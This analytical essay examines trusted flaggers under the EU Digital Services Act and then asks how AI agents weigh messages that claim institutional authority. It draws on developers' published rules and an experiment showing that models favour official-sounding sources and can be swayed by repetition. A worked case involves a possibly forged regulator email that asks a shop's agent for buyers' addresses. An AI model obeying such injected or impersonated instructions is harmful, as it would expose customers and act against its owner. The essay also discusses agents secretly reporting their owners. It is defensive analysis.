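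A new Online Monitoring and Response Centre would watch public posts about migration and the EU's external borders. Jahangir lists subjects including unauthorised crossings, smuggling, violence at borders and damage to border infrastructure, as well as disinformation and what the proposal calls hybrid threats. The centre would notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities for orders to remove content under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, or to hand over information about users under Article 10. It could work with authorities outside the EU to respond to the content it finds. The Commission would have to draw up a crisis protocol for the external borders.

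The Commission says it needs the centre to counter smugglers who organise crossings on social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, cites a Politico report that social media played a central role in July, when thousands of migrants crossed into the Spanish exclave of Ceuta within a few hours. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP critical of the plan, considers it legitimate to remove advertisements for people smuggling but objects to the breadth of the monitoring. Much disinformation is lawful, and a trusted flagger may report only illegal content, so the centre would monitor many posts that it could not report in that role.

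In November, 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the new powers. In a letter to Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Magnus Brunner, they argued that platforms would inevitably treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubted that national authorities would judge an EU agency's request for an order independently, or that users would learn what had happened and be able to contest it. EFF signed the letter, and in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, Gullo (2026) also objects to Frontex itself, which she says has failed to protect people's human rights.

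The Commission replies that its proposal respects the difference between notices and orders, because platforms would still decide what to do with a notice. Virkkunen also said that Frontex would have to apply for the status like anyone else, but that she expected regulators to approve it because of its "special expertise". The application would presumably go to the Polish coordinator, as Frontex has its seat in Warsaw. A commissioner's public prediction makes it harder for any coordinator to refuse. Frontex would also easily meet the legal test of independence, because it doesn't depend on a platform.

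The Commission's own draft guidelines seem to recommend otherwise. Paragraph 31 recommends that national authorities with the power to issue Article 9 orders "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". Public authorities without that power remain eligible, as does a department of a larger authority if it has "sufficient management and operational autonomy" and cannot issue such orders itself.

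In the draft's good example, a coordinator refuses the status to a market surveillance authority that can order removals, because platforms would not know in which capacity the authority was writing. In its bad example, an autonomous department of a public authority cannot issue orders, but a platform treats its notices as orders anyway. Responsibility falls on the coordinator in the first example and on the platform in the second. The second example also shows that separating the powers on paper may not change how a platform reacts.

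Asha Allen, who heads the European office of the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology, told Jahangir that the Frontex proposal goes against paragraph 31. It probably doesn't violate the paragraph's literal wording, which covers national authorities that can issue orders, while Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. But the reasoning behind the first example applies to Frontex too. A platform that rejected a Frontex notice might soon receive an order about the same post from a national authority, at Frontex's request, so it would have to treat every notice as a possible first warning.

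The Global Network Initiative finds paragraph 31 too weak even for national bodies. The draft sets no criteria for "sufficient" autonomy. Even a police unit that cannot issue orders may be investigating the person whose post it reports, which would give it an interest in the outcome. The group would exclude police forces altogether. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) extends the warning to bodies with "undue proximity to government actors", which could include private groups.

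The legal scholar Jacob van de Kerkhof uses the term "censorship-by-proxy" for the danger that the state will act through a platform's enforcement. According to Sekwenz and colleagues' summary of his 2024 analysis of trusted flaggers in the Netherlands, giving public authorities a formal status can worsen problems for free expression and the rule of law for this reason. He calls for stronger safeguards of legality and proportionality and clearer limits on flagging by the state. Someone whose post is removed on the state's orders can challenge the state's decision, but if a platform removes the post under its own rules after a notice, the dispute is with the company, and the state's role may never come to light.

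Defenders reply that a flagger cannot force a platform to act. Lenoir (2024), in *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers*, argues that a flagger working for political interests would have limited power, because a very large platform could refuse its notices and look to the Irish coordinator or the Commission for protection. This is a good answer for a flagger that serves one national government, but it is less reassuring for Frontex, because the Commission wants the agency to have trusted flagger status.

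### Referrals that do the work of orders

German police figures show how well a non-binding request can work when the sender can follow it with an order. The Federal Criminal Police Office issues Germany's orders to remove terrorist content within one hour. It usually starts with a referral, a request that the hosting service is free to refuse. If the item is terrorist content, the police check after two working days whether it is still online and, if necessary, issue an order.

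The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, can also fine German hosting services for ignoring these orders. Its *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) covers orders and referrals. The number of referrals for 2024 can be calculated from the increase it reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding removal orders | 482 | 245 |
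| Non-binding referrals | 17,045 | 29,792 |
| Share of referrals followed by removal or blocking | 87.4% | 93.2% |

Hosting services carried out 99.2 per cent of the binding orders in 2025, and the rate for voluntary referrals was within six percentage points of that. The police sent about 120 referrals for every order. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall in orders to the growing amount of terrorist content that services remove after a referral.

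The totals do not prove that explanation. Services left up about 2,150 referred items in 2024 and 2,020 in 2025, a fall of 6 per cent, while the number of orders fell by 49 per cent. Many referrals may concern content that is criminal but not terrorist, and the police cannot use these orders for such content. The number of terrorist items left up may therefore have fallen much more than the total, but only separate figures for terrorist content could confirm this.

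High compliance may also have causes other than fear. The referred items usually break a service's own terms, so it might have removed many of them no matter who reported them. But a service that doubts a referral has little reason to refuse it if an order may follow two days later. If it complies, the person who posted the item loses the protections attached to an order. In 2025 the police received objections to six orders, and those orders were withdrawn. The agency gives no count of objections to the 29,792 referrals or of referrals that turned out to be wrong.

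### The state as funder

A government can also influence a flagger by paying for it. REspect! im Netz, the German flagger for hate speech, gets 90 per cent of its funding from the federal family ministry, through the programme "Demokratie leben!" ("Live democracy!"), and from Bavaria's ministry for family and social affairs. The youth foundation that runs it provides the rest. Critics have called trusted flaggers an opinion police since the system began, according to heise online. They presumably suspect that an organisation that needs a ministry's money will report the posts that ministers dislike. Lenoir, who is broadly sympathetic to trusted flaggers, also writes that an association that gets 80 per cent of its funds from a government agency can raise concerns.

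REspect! has safeguards. Its own lawyers and the Federal Criminal Police Office both check an item before REspect! notifies a platform. Only a court can decide on punishment. The foundation's board members are not employed by or dependent on hosting services, and the foundation took no donations from such companies in 2025.

The last two safeguards protect REspect! from platforms, but the critics are worried about the state. The police check makes unfounded reports less likely, but it also adds a second state body to the process. REspect! describes no rule that would stop a ministry from influencing its priorities, and it has no legal duty to publish one. The Global Network Initiative points out that the draft guidelines would leave this gap open. In the guidelines' template for annual reports, flaggers explain how they stay independent of platforms, but not of the police or other parts of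 the state.

The published figures give the critics little support. Insults to politicians accounted for less than 6 per cent of REspect!'s notices in 2025. But REspect! could still be biased in choosing which cases to pass on, and neither the amount of public money nor the list of safeguards can show whether it is. If it received equally harsh insults against politicians of two parties and passed on mainly those against the governing party, every notice could still be accurate. REspect! could answer this suspicion by publishing, for each party, how many insults the public reported and how many it passed on.

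Governments may also influence the coordinator that awards the status. Lenoir notes that some EU countries lack independent regulators, and that a politically motivated coordinator could reject groups that defend minorities or favour groups that share its politics. A rejected group could apply in another country, but he calls this costly and inconvenient. Wrongful approvals spread more easily than wrongful rejections. The status is valid across the EU, so a flagger accredited by one biased coordinator gets priority on platforms in every member state.

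### Industry as flagger

Flaggers that work for businesses can raise money more easily because their clients or members profit from the removals. They are well represented on the European Commission's list, where 23 of the first 70 entries as of April 2026 had intellectual property as one of their fields. CropLife Lietuva, which represents pesticide makers in Lithuania, is accredited for illegal products, and the Estonian banking association is accredited for scams and fraud, among other fields.

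Companies are often the best at recognizing counterfeits of their own products. They also tend to report clearer cases than groups that report hate speech. One flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that its "very high success rate" was partly because copyright is "a little more black and white" than political content. But companies may report selectively. For example, a pesticide association has good reason to look for counterfeits of its members' products, but no incentive to look for illegal products that its members sell.

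The draft guidelines would let private companies, including rights holders, become trusted flaggers. Brandstätter (2026) reports that regulators should scrutinize commercial applicants more closely and assess what protects their independence and objectivity (*Private companies can become ‘trusted flaggers,’ EU digital law draft guidance says*). BVDW (2026), the German digital industry's association, objects that Article 22 does not distinguish between commercial and other applicants. BVDW wants recognition to depend instead on the quality of an applicant's notices, which would also guard against large numbers of faulty automated notices.

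BVDW is right about the wording of the conditions. But a test of notice quality would catch careless flaggers and miss a trade association that accurately reports only its members' rivals. Article 22 requires flaggers to work objectively, and a coordinator could reasonably read that as covering whom they report as well as how accurate their reports are. The coordinator could then ask a commercial applicant how it chooses its targets and whether it would report a member.

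Even honest commercial flaggers can crowd out others. Lenoir warns that notices from large companies may take up so much of platforms' attention that groups without a commercial interest, and small firms that cannot afford to monitor the internet, lose out. Priority helps less as more notices receive it. A child-protection hotline gains little from being in the fast queue if thousands of copyright complaints are ahead of it. An AI company that adopted the Commission's list would have the same problem unless it also set priorities by subject.

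### Dependence on platforms

Article 22 names platforms as the only outside influence, but its independence requirement is open to interpretation. A staff member at one flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that applicants had to prove they received no money from platforms, or only negligible amounts. Yet the researchers found platforms among the funders listed on the websites of their interviewees' organisations. Under the draft guidelines, financial support from platforms is "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence.

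BVDW welcomes that sentence. It argues that a strict rule would exclude expert organisations with mixed funding, and that the amount and conditions of the money matter more than whether there is any. Euroconsumers agrees, and wants coordinators to ask for further details of funding and cooperation only in exceptional cases, when they have concrete signs of a problem. Euroconsumers has an interest in the answer because it describes partnerships with companies, including platforms, as part of a modern consumer group's work. Its proposal would also be hard to apply, because a coordinator can hardly spot the signs of a harmful agreement it has not seen.

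Platforms can influence flaggers without paying them, because they design the forms flaggers must use. Until April 2025, TikTok let REspect! use a tool that could report many items at once and kept a record of every notice and its result. TikTok then replaced it with a process in which staff must open and report each post separately. The new process provides no reference numbers and doesn't let flaggers export data. X makes flaggers pass a test to prove they are human after every three notices, and three tests after six. Another flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that a platform sent it a link that worked for one hour and accepted at most ten web addresses.

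One interviewee suspected that this was deliberate, because flaggers "take out the revenue". The researchers did not interview platforms and leave open whether it was. Either way, a platform that makes reporting slow receives fewer notices, and a platform that gives out no data makes it harder for flaggers to show how it treated them. Appelman and Leerssen's third reading fits well here, because the flagger has an official title but the platform controls how useful the title is.

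Flaggers sometimes challenge platforms. The federation of German consumer organisations complained to the coordinator about what it considered Google's breach of the Act. One organisation that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed saw a need to approach its coordinator after a platform had repeatedly declined its complaints. Official status may make such challenges easier than a voluntary scheme does, because a platform cannot withdraw that status from a flagger that complains.

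### Selection by cost

Sekwenz and colleagues conducted the longest study of the burden that trusted flagger status places on an organisation. On 30 October 2025 they wrote to all 46 trusted flaggers then on the official list. Seven organisations took part, and the researchers interviewed eight people in seven sessions of about an hour each. They asked about applications, resources and relations with platforms, and also examined the organisations' websites. They then discussed their findings with seven participants in a 90-minute online workshop, where nobody disputed the main themes.

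Accreditation took one organisation six to seven months, and its staff spent more than 200 hours answering questions and filling in paperwork. Applicants had to provide financial and organisational data and prove their legal and language skills. Accreditation brought no money, but flaggers then have to collect evidence, file notices in a different way for each platform, follow up the replies and write an annual report. At one organisation this work fell to "whoever has time", and at another it was added to everyone's existing duties without a budget.

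The cost also affects which organisations apply. One interviewee knew of some that had decided not to because they would not be compensated. Sekwenz and colleagues expect causes with money and staff to find a flagger and under-represented communities to remain without one, as they were before the Act. They fear that regulators will then consider the problem solved. Flaggers also keep strictly to their registered field, so an existing flagger is unlikely to take up a new kind of abuse outside it.

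These conclusions go somewhat beyond the interviews. The researchers spoke only to organisations that had obtained the status, so their evidence about those that never applied is second-hand, and they do not list the missing causes. The seven that took part may also have had more complaints or more time than the 39 others. But a group of NGOs made the same prediction while the law was still a draft, warning that most of them could not meet the planned reporting duties. In Media Diversity Institute's *Trusted flaggers raise a red flag*, they asked legislators to drop the duties or create a fund to cover the cost. The final law kept an annual report and created no fund.

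The best argument for accreditation, which Lenoir attributes to optimists, is that many different groups can take part in moderation, so that no single authority controls it and people who suffer online attacks can use what they know about them. That works only if those groups can afford to join. Public funding would help them, but it would expose them to the suspicion that REspect! faces. Lenoir suggests public money in the short term and more varied sources later, which may be the best available compromise. A fund with fixed criteria and no ministry in charge of individual grants would be safer still.

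An official list is therefore a poor guide for an AI company deciding who deserves to be heard. If the company gave extra weight only to listed organisations, it too would favour those with the time to get accredited, and an expert group that could not spare 200 hours would get no more weight than an anonymous visitor.

### Pressure against flaggers

Flaggers also face pressure to report less. According to heise online, the United States imposed sanctions on two leading figures at HateAid, and REspect! became the target of hatred, ridicule and defamation. Germany had only four trusted flaggers at the time, and the other two, which deal with online trade and consumer protection, were much less controversial. The sanctions affect the individuals and leave HateAid's status in place, but anyone thinking of running a hate speech hotline will take note of them.

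The duty to publish figures can make this worse. Lenoir observes that critics can use almost any removal rate against a flagger. If platforms remove half of what it reports, critics can say it reports too much, and if they remove 95 per cent, critics can say it has too much power. He also points to lawsuits against misinformation researchers in the United States, which took up their time and money. One of Sekwenz's interviewees worried that platforms would try to discredit flaggers' evidence in court, and described flaggers' work as "making ourselves vulnerable, working for free".

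EFF and ARTICLE 19, among the strictest critics of flagging by the state, want non-governmental flaggers protected from abusive campaigns because such campaigns can threaten the flaggers' independence. The two positions are consistent, because a group that avoids controversial cases for fear of a foreign government has lost some of its independence, just like a group that pursues cases to please its own government. This fear would be hard to notice, because a flagger's figures don't include the posts it was too afraid to report.

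### Privileges for the people who post

Martin Husovec, co-author of the maze experiment, has proposed balancing the privileges of trusted flaggers with matching ones for "trusted content creators". Creators with a good record of lawful publishing could earn better protection against notices, just as flaggers with a good record get faster treatment. A platform might, for example, have to hear from such a creator before removing a post, or have a senior moderator review the notice.

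Bayes' rule supports the idea, because the poster's record is evidence too. The accredited hotline's report raised the chance that a customer's doubtful photo was illegal from 5 to 51 per cent. If only one in 200 doubtful photos from long-standing customers is illegal, the same report raises the chance to 9 per cent. A receiver that checks the hotline's record but not the customer's will overestimate the chance that a long-standing customer's photo is illegal. But the privilege would also protect a trusted customer who did post an illegal picture, or a criminal who had taken over that customer's account.

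The EU already has something similar for the press under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act. According to Brussels Signal's *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026), a hostile account of EU rules on online content, the largest platforms must give recognised media reasons before suspending or demoting them, allow 24 hours for a reply and handle their complaints first. To qualify, a publication must declare that it is subject to a national regulator or a widely recognised system of self-regulation. Brussels Signal complains that established organisations control whether most online media can qualify. It adds that Commission guidelines of February 2026 encourage platforms to involve members of Commission-funded networks in reviewing the declarations.

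The complaint is partisan, but the difficulty is real. A privilege for creators requires some body to decide who counts as trusted, and that body is open to the same influences as a coordinator. Small and new publishers would also struggle to qualify, just as small charities struggle to become flaggers. The furniture retailer could avoid most of this by relying on its own records. It could tell its agent to contact any supplier with years of correct invoices before holding a payment over a regulator's report, and no outside body would have to certify the supplier.

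## How AI assistants and agents treat an institution's message

If the retailer has not told its agent how to handle a message from a regulator, the agent relies on the general rules that its model's developer trained it to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published such rules, and the companies largely agree on who may give a model instructions.

### The published rules

Anthropic sets out the rules for its assistant Claude in a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, names Claude's principals as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its service, and the end users. Everyone else is a non-principal party, including the people whose emails Claude reads. Under the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should treat an instruction from such a party, or from a document or search result,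 as information. If a user shares an email that contains an instruction for Claude, Claude should note the instruction and then do what its principals want.

Claude should give very little weight to an unverified claim of office. By default, it should doubt that a message comes from Anthropic, its most trusted principal, so it has at least as much reason to doubt a stranger who claims to be a regulator. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution also has no tier for institutions that have proved who they are. A regulator that fully proved its identity would still be a non-principal party unless it deployed or used Claude itself. But Claude may trust a reliable source more than a poor one, so it can believe a regulator more readily than an anonymous visitor.

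OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each has an authority level that settles conflicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, summarises the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data "ignored by default". The model still reads such data, but instructions in it have no authority unless OpenAI, a developer or a user grants it.

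The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives malicious instructions hidden in a website as an example of how a third party can mislead the assistant. A regulator's email would reach the retailer's agent in a similar way, as text the agent fetches from an inbox. The sender's title doesn't change the email's rank in the chain of command, which has no level for verified institutions. OpenAI explains elsewhere that a model that treats an untrusted instruction as authoritative may act against policy or the intentions of the developer and user.

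Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The draft concerns model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command that ranks the code first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Files, web content, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. An email from someone claiming to hold office would therefore give the sender no right to instruct the model, and a regulator has no rank of its own. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, and Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train them.

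Under all three sets of rules, the retailer can still tell its agent to stop selling any product that a named authority reports as dangerous. The authority's report would trigger the instruction, but the agent would be following the retailer, which could withdraw the instruction the next day.

The companies treat government demands differently when they receive them directly. Microsoft's *Achieving our mission* promises that the company will verify whether a government's demand for user data or content removal is valid and binding. An agent that answers a regulator on its own skips that step unless its instructions include an equivalent check.

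### Requests for more caution

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should examine a request to loosen its behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful. Suppose the retailer allows its agent to swear, and a customer's message contains a line, supposedly from the retailer, telling the agent to stop. The agent can't tell who wrote the line, but it doesn't need to, because it would also stop if the customer asked. If the retailer had forbidden swearing and the line allowed it, it would matter a great deal who wrote the line.

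A sender claiming to represent an institution needs to prove its authority only if its request depends on that authority. An assistant can add a safety warning to its advice on gas heaters without proof that a regulator asked for it, because an extra warning takes readers only a few seconds to read. A request to leave out the warning does need proof, since obeying someone posing as a regulator could get somebody killed.

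Caution can do harm, though. A rival toymaker could pose as a regulator in the week before Christmas and ask a hundred shops to stop selling a popular doll. Every entry in Italy's Piracy Shield was a request to block access, and some cut off websites that had nothing to do with football. Restrictions do less harm when they are short, visible to the people they affect and easy to reverse.

Some requests are cautious for one person and risky for another. "Send us the buyers' addresses so that we can warn them" sounds protective, but it exposes the buyers if the sender is lying. The agent should therefore consider who would be harmed by each action, and how badly, if the message were false, even when the subject line contains the word "safety".

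### How models weigh sources in experiments

Language models already favour some kinds of sources, whether or not a developer has decided that they should. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took 373 invented people, organisations, products and other subjects and changed one fact at a time, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. For example, two tables might give the same invented woman different nationalities.

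The researchers first asked the models to choose between the two facts without any source. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. If a model gave an answer a probability of 50 per cent without sources and 60 per cent when it was attributed to a government agency, the effect was 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

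All 13 models favoured a fact with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government sources highest, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 ranked both institutional sources above both individual ones. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A private person's age, gender and academic title made little difference.

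These agencies did not exist, and the models had no proof that the information came from them. An official-sounding name was enough to shift the answer. A sender who falsely claims an official position can therefore gain some of the weight that a real institution deserves.

Repetition could overturn the order. The researchers set one table from a government agency against social media claims that they presented in three ways:

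| What supported the social media claim | Average change in the models' source preference |
|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 6.17 points |
| Two identical tables, each naming a different user | 33.90 points |
| Two identical tables naming the same user | 30.04 points |

Every model came to favour the social media claim over the government's in both arrangements with identical tables. When a single table named two users, the models still favoured the government's claim. Repeating the same user's table adds no evidence, but it shifted the models' preference about five times as much as naming a second user did. An agent with this weakness could give three copies of a complaint more weight than one careful letter from a regulator.

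Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition. This helped somewhat, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. Additional training of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, worked better in combination with a prompt about credibility. When the choice was between a government source and no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source.

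Asking a model which sources it trusts is also a poor way to predict how it will act. The researchers compared models' stated judgements with their choices in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139, the stated judgement pointed the same way as the choices but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way. A retailer that wants to know how its agent treats regulators should send it test messages and watch what it does.

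The models also rarely treated the conflict as unanswerable, although nothing in the tables could settle it. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named the sources, nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 13 per cent. An agent might not ask its owner about such a conflict unless someone tells it when to ask.

The experiment is a limited guide to how the retailer's agent would behave. The models it tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, and they had to pick an answer immediately, without reasoning or looking anything up. The two facts were equally plausible by design, so even a small preference could determine the choice. A modern agent that can open a public register may behave much better. The experiment measured a default tendency, and a developer would have to test whether it persists in a finished product.

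Models used as judges of other models' answers have a related weakness. Schuster and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 of authority bias in such judges, the tendency to rate an answer more highly because an authority appears to support it. Experimenters can test for it by adding an invented reference to an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. The bias would matter if a platform used a model to screen notices. A hotline's name is legitimate evidence that a picture is illegal, but it shouldn't also make a weak legal argument look strong, because that would count the sender's status twice.

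### Three positions

The published rules leave developers free to let the principals decide everything, tell their models to give messages from verified institutions extra weight as evidence, or make some institutions principals with limited powers.

One argument for letting the principals decide is that they bear the responsibility. The retailer answers for its shop to customers, courts and tax inspectors, so it should decide whom its agent listens to. The rule is also easy to understand and hard to exploit, because a title carries no authority with the agent unless the owner has granted it. An institution keeps its legal powers and can still write to the owner or serve an order. A developer that sells its model in a hundred countries also doesn't have to decide which governments the model should listen to.

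Owners cannot foresee every message, so when their instructions don't cover one, an agent has to guess what they would want. Most retailers would want to hear about a safety regulator's warning before hearing about a late parcel. An agent that follows only its principals will therefore often give the regulator extra weight, because it assumes the owner would.

Supporters of extra evidential weight want the developer to build it in openly. A regulator has laboratories and accident reports, while the agent has a product description and some photos. Treating the two as equally informed would be foolish, and the experiments suggest that models already don't. A written rule could tie the weight to a checked identity, a field of expertise and a record of accuracy, none of which affected how the models responded to an official-sounding name. The institution still couldn't give the agent instructions,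 because its expertise about toys doesn't give it authority over a shop.

An AI system could give institutions too much weight or favour the wrong ones. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible on matters that affect them. A developer would have to let specific evidence outweigh an institution's general reputation. The system might also begin to obey institutions instead of just giving their messages extra weight, as platforms seem to do when they fear the sender.

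A limited institutional principal would have a short list of powers that the agent must respect even if its owner objects. For example, a product-safety authority might only be able to suspend a sale for 24 hours. The best argument for such powers is that some owners, such as a trader with 2,000 dangerous heaters in stock, have a strong reason to tell their agents to ignore warnings. The public already accepts that inspectors can act against a shopkeeper's wishes. An agent that sells all night may also do a lot of damage before an order reaches its owner. Narrow, published powers might also be safer than the vague influence that institutions already have.

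Yet this would give institutions a power that the law may not have given them. An inspector who closes a shop must usually state a legal basis and face an appeal, and a message to an agent could bypass both. The developer would also have to maintain a list of institutions and their powers for every country, and governments would press the developer to lengthen it. Anyone who stole an authority's login could instruct every agent that recognises that authority. The German police figures on terrorist content suggest that institutions get most of what they ask for without this power.

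### An unsafe toy

The furniture retailer also sells a stuffed bear for children's rooms. At nine on a Friday evening, its agent receives an email in the name of the national market regulator, which checks the safety of goods on sale. The email warns that the bear's plastic eyes come off and could choke a child. It asks the agent to remove the listing and send the names and addresses of all 312 buyers. It cites no legal order. The owner will not read messages until eight the next morning.

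The table shows what the agent would do under each position if the retailer has left no instructions on the matter.

| Part of the message | Principals decide | Extra evidential weight | Limited institutional principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bear is unsafe | Considers the claim and alerts the owner | Treats it as strong evidence once the sender's identity is clear | Treats it as strong evidence once the sender's identity is clear |
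| Remove the listing | Pauses sales only if it concludes that the owner would want this | Pauses sales until the owner decides | Pauses sales for the period that the regulator's powers allow |
| Send the buyers' names | Declines and asks the owner | Declines and asks the owner | Declines and asks the owner, unless this is among the listed powers |

The positions differ less than their supporters might expect. Under all three, the agent would probably stop selling the bear overnight and would normally not hand over the names. The reason for the pause matters mainly if the owner rejects it. An agent with an institutional principal would then keep the sale suspended because the regulator has the power to suspend it. Under the other two positions, the agent would follow the owner's decision, within the limits of what it is willing to do.

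The pause is easy to justify. Suppose the retailer sells two bears an hour and makes 8 euros on each. Eleven hours without sales cost it at most 176 euros, and some customers will come back on Saturday. If the warning is true, the pause keeps 22 bears from reaching children. The agent could reasonably act on these figures even if it doubted that the email was genuine. It should hide the listing rather than delete it.

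Now suppose it is the last Friday before Christmas and the retailer sells 400 bears an hour. A pause until morning would cost up to 35,200 euros, but it would also keep 4,400 possibly dangerous bears off the market. The possible loss and the possible benefit grow in proportion, so the case for a pause is as good as before. But the stakes are now high enough to justify a phone call to the owner, so the agent should call at once instead of waiting for the morning.

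In the meantime, the agent can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the sender. It can search the public list of recalled products, compare the batch number and read the retailer's customer reviews. If two parents wrote in May that an eye had come off, the retailer has a problem no matter who sent the email. The agent can also contact the regulator at an address it finds independently, since a reply would only reach whoever sent the email.

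Sharing the names needs a different kind of justification, as did sharing the customer's address that the police force wanted. If the email is fake, a fraudster would have 312 home addresses and a believable story about a refund, and the agent could not take the list back. The agent should therefore decline unless there is a legal basis for the disclosure and the owner approves it, however reliable the regulator is about toys.

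The regulator's purpose may not require the names. The retailer can send the warning to the 312 buyers itself, without sharing their addresses. The agent could draft the email on Friday night and ask the owner to approve it. It shouldn't send the email without approval based on an unconfirmed message, because a false recall would frighten parents and damage the manufacturer. If the regulator wants the names for an investigation, it can seek an order.

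An agent should ask its owner before it discloses anything about another person or does something it cannot undo. It should also ask when an action would be expensive and the only evidence comes from the sender. An instruction to keep the request from the owner is a reason to show the owner the message immediately. The agent can make a short, reversible pause without permission if it tells the owner right away.

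Asking does not suspend the retailer's legal duties. Hennis points out that the ranking in Microsoft's draft does not change legal obligations. A retailer that knows of a dangerous toy may have to act whether or not its agent recognises the regulator, so the agent should mark the message as urgent and say that a legal duty may apply.

### Divided loyalty

The retailer's interests may conflict with the regulator's, and an agent that answers to both would then have to act against one of them. The same problem is more personal for someone whose assistant manages their mail and accounts. If the tax authority were a principal of that assistant, even for a narrow purpose, the user would have to wonder what the assistant might tell it. Some users would stop asking the assistant honest questions about their taxes, including questions whose answers would have helped them pay the right amount.

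Professions such as law have long had to reconcile loyalty to clients with obedience to the law. The exceptions to a lawyer's duty of confidentiality are few and public, and the client knows about them before the first meeting. If a developer ever gave an institution powers over an agent, the developer would owe users the same openness. A secret power would be worse than a broad one that everybody knows about, because people could not adjust what they told the agent.

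An agent can also refuse to do harm without taking orders from an institution. Suppose the owner reads the warning on Saturday, has no reason to doubt it and tells the agent to keep selling the bear. The agent could refuse and explain why. It would be acting on its own limits, using the regulator's message as evidence. Hennis reports a comparable rule in Microsoft's draft, which says its models should fail in a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. An agent's ability to refuse weakens the case for an institutional principal, which rests largely on owners who ignore warnings, but doesn't remove it, because the owner can still list the bear by hand.

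Secretly reporting a shop's owner to the regulator is a more serious step than openly refusing to help. An agent that emailed the regulator a list of the shop's dangerous products might protect some children, but it would also report honest shops when it had misunderstood something. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should for now essentially rule out reporting its principals' misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. If the agent refuses openly, the owner can see its objection and correct any mistake.

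The agent has duties to customers too. When the buyer of a bear chats with the shop's agent, the buyer is a user and the retailer is the operator. Under the constitution, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests, for example by having it collect their data without authorisation. The agent therefore needs the retailer's approval to give the regulator the buyers' names, but that approval isn't enough if the disclosure would be unlawful.

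### One rule in millions of copies

Unlike a shopkeeper who receives the email about the bear and makes one decision, a developer that trains a model to respond in a certain way makes the decision for every shop that uses the model. The developer therefore has to consider everyone who might send such an email, as well as the regulator who sent this one.

Imagine that 1,000 shops each receive an email like it over a year, that each has 312 buyers, and that 950 of the emails are genuine. If every shop paused sales, 950 dangers would be stopped and 50 shops would lose a night's trade for nothing. If every shop sent its buyers' names and addresses, fraudsters would get those of 15,600 people. Sending them would gain little even in the 950 genuine cases, because the shops could have warned the buyers themselves. A 5 per cent error rate is therefore tolerable for pausing sales but too high for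 sending buyers' details.

Anthropic lists correlation as one of the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Every copy of a model generation has the same weights, so the copies make similar choices and their consistent mistakes compound. If a regulator mistakenly names a safe bear as dangerous, the manufacturer could lose its whole market within a minute without any authority ordering it. Human shopkeepers would respond more slowly and in different ways. That delay is dangerous if the bear is unsafe, but it gives somebody time to notice if the regulator has made an error.

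The agents could then mistake their own agreement for confirmation. An agent that finds 400 other shops have withdrawn the bear may take this as strong evidence of danger, even if all those shops' agents run on the same model and received the same email. Agents should therefore share the evidence behind a withdrawal, such as a laboratory report or a customer's photo of the loose eye, and not just the withdrawal itself.

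Uniform behaviour also attracts attackers and governments. A forged message that works on one agent works on all of them, so attackers have reason to spend months on the forgery. A government that wants a book to disappear from shops would no longer need to persuade each bookseller if one change to a model's default rule had the same effect. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping the default narrow and letting each owner decide whether to add stronger forms of deference. If the default is only a short pause and an alert, the worst result of a successful forgery is a night of lost sales in many shops at once. That could still be expensive in December, which would be a reason to limit how many shops can pause the same product in response to one message before a person reviews it.

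## Proving that a message comes from the institution

Before giving the email about the stuffed bear any extra weight, the retailer's agent has to establish that the market regulator sent it. That involves four claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

- **The institution exists.** Anyone can invent a "European Toy Safety Office" and give it a website.
- **It holds the status it claims.** A real consumer group may never have had accreditation, or may have it only for financial scams.
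- **The sender may act for it.** A regulator's staff includes press officers and trainees, and few of them may issue warnings about toys.
- **The message is unaltered and current.** Someone could edit a genuine warning to name a competitor's bear, or send it again three years later.

### Why the text of a message cannot prove them

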